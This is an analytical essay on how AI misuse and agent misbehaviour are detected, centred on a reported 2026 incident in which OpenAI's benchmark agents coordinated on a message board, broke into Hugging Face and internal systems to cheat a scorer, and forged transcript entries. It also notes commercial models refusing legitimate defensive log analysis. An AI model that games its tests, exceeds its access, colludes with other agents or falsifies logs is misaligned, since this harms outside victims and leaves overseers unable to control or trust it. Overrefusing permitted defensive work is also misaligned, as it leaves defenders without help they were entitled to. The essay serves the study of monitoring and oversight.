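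Protecting users' privacy makes rare misuse harder to see. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how Clio's summaries could leak private information, explains that Clio removes groups with few conversations or users, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. Another model then grades each remaining summary for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5. If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are hazardous and form three groups of about 33, Clio deletes all three groups. If the same 100 are instead grouped with 5,000 ordinary programming requests, they make up about 2% of that group, and the summary may not mention them.

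Clio is therefore better suited to detecting large-scale misuse. Anthropic reported that Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that checks each request separately would not have flagged them. This pattern is a collective anomaly, a type that Yang and colleagues' survey did not cover.

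Threat reports often give little detail about the first sign of trouble. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for espionage. The company said it had detected suspicious activity in mid-September. A classifier, a fixed rule or an analyst could have raised that first suspicion, so the case is not good evidence for any one of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

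An attack by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 is much better documented. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

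OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

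The next table covers this attack, related events at OpenAI, and an earlier case in which agents gained access to an Australian Medicare portal. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents began leaving messages for one another | May 12 | An OpenAI team observed it around May 26 | About two weeks |
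| Access to the Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI learned of it in August | At least six weeks |
| Agents took administrator access to an internal OpenAI service | June 26 | A security tool flagged network scanning on June 27; responders found the administrator access on July 5, after an outage | One day to the first alert, nine to the finding |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, through language-model triage of security data; disclosed July 16 | At most five days |
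| Tracing of that attack to OpenAI's agents | July 11–13 | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing evidence on July 20 | Nine days from the start |
| Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related activity | Same day |

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On June 27, responders traced the network scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Network scanning is usually suspicious, but here the agents' hacking assignment readily explained it.

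OpenAI responded more strongly after the July 4 outage, taking the service offline, revoking the agents' credentials and restricting what they could request. OpenAI resumed the cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents reached the public internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

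The July 19 alert concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 the same day. In those five and a half hours, the agents, which work without breaks, took control of one of the underlying machines.

While investigating this alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had left behind. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data.

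### Which kind of detection worked

The discovery of a break-in at Hugging Face is the strongest candidate for a success of anomaly detection. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an "anomaly-detection pipeline" in which a language model separates real signals from daily noise in its security data. Several signals together revealed the break-in, but the disclosure does not explain what produced them. They may have come from statistical comparisons with normal activity, from fixed rules, or from both.

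Fixed rules and statistical detectors can give different results when unusual behaviour has become common. Suppose a fixed rule flags any machine that contacts more than 50 network ports in a minute, and a machine contacts 100. The rule raises an alarm regardless of the machine's history, while a statistical detector compares the count with that history. If the machine normally contacts four ports a minute, with a standard deviation of two, 100 is 48 standard deviations above average. But if hacking agents have been using the machine for weeks, the average might be 80 and the standard deviation 40, so 100 looks ordinary. The fixed rule would still raise an alarm, but by then alarms would be so frequent that people might ignore them.

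OpenAI's security tool flagged "port sweep activity" in June and "unusual" calls in July. The wording suggests that a rule triggered the first alert and a comparison with normal use triggered the second, but the report does not specify how the tool works. An outage drew attention on July 5. Evidence from an outside victim revealed the connection to Hugging Face. This was partly luck, because OpenAI asked about credentials that the victim had already replaced.

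More sensitive detectors might not have helped much, because OpenAI did notice the agents' behavior and people decided it was tolerable. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of detecting each of the 1,200 agents on the message board, and the chances were independent, it would miss all of them about six times in a million. The chances were not independent, because the agents behaved alike, but the calculation shows why a large group is easier to detect than a single bad run.

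The attack also exposed a weakness of classifiers that judge single requests. Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which contained real attack commands. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

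### Monitoring sequences of actions

OpenAI has since expanded its use of language models to review agents. The reviewing models read an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), tool use and sequences of actions. They look for problems including deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security. OpenAI aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools.

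A reviewer with a list of bad behaviours is more like a harm classifier than an anomaly detector, because its developers have to decide what it looks for. It can detect that an agent is trying to cheat, which a count of network connections cannot reveal. OpenAI is also adding sensors for anomalies on individual machines, checks on the volume of outgoing data, and decoys to attract intruders. Nobody doing ordinary work has a reason to touch a decoy, so its alarm needs no model of normal behaviour.

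The company also now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a reviewer finding something worrying, and severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule would have applied to the scanning in June, provided the alert counted as severe enough. Hugging Face, which was attacked over a weekend, also changed its alerts so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day.

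OpenAI claims that its current reviewing system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because some agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI knew what the system had to find, and says that hindsight had made it better at finding such behaviour in old records. Lee and Kang found that this kind of knowledge can inflate results for image detectors. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claim, which was outside the scope of their investigation.

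OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with this claim, and Hugging Face gives none for its own pipeline. The rate matters because, under the new rule, any false alarm that staff could not resolve in time would halt legitimate work. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the reviewer wrongly flagged 1%, staff would receive 200 false alarms, which would take 100 hours to investigate at half an hour each.

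OpenAI also says that the classifiers in its public products would have flagged the agents' high-risk output in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ExploitGym asks for working attacks, so a classifier could also flag an agent that stayed entirely within its assignment. The useful test is whether a reviewer can distinguish those agents from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's results for auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, are more relevant. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested, but OpenAI again does not report how many harmless actions would have been flagged.

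No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. An operator with limited time might start triage with long runs on tasks that no model has solved.

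The overall rate of bad behaviour can stay steady while the behaviour becomes more serious. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that the agents should not have shared, had risen sharply. A drift monitor that tracked only the total would have raised no alarm. The agents had also been using message boards in training since May, so a detector's baseline could already have included this behaviour.

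Reviewers also depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had created false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated by making one command look like another. All the cases they saw were small, and OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

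Accurate records of individual agents may still not reveal harmful coordination between them. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* worried that this might not be obvious in any one transcript, and added that staff may see only summaries of hundreds of runs, written by models inclined to excuse the agents. To detect such coordination, a reviewer would have to compare agents with one another, much as Clio compares conversations. OpenAI lists unauthorized coordination between agents among the signs that should trigger an escalation, but it has not published a measurement of how well its reviewers detect it.

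### The incidents that become public

The incidents in the table above are a selected sample, because someone had to notice each one, trace it to an AI system and publish it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks.

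The public record probably exaggerates how often outside victims discover incidents. Suppose internal monitors stop 90 of 100 incidents and the other ten reach a victim. If companies publish one in ten of the incidents they contain and eight of the ten victims go public, the public record will contain nine internal detections and eight victim reports. Monitors would seem to catch about half of all incidents instead of 90%. But the recorded delays make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out incidents that nobody has noticed yet.

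Investigators also depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI set the questions and dates for the investigation by METR and Redwood Research and could redact non-public information, although the investigators say that any important redactions were explained. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

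METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. To be useful for judging detectors, the logs would also need to include false alarms and incidents that monitors stopped early.
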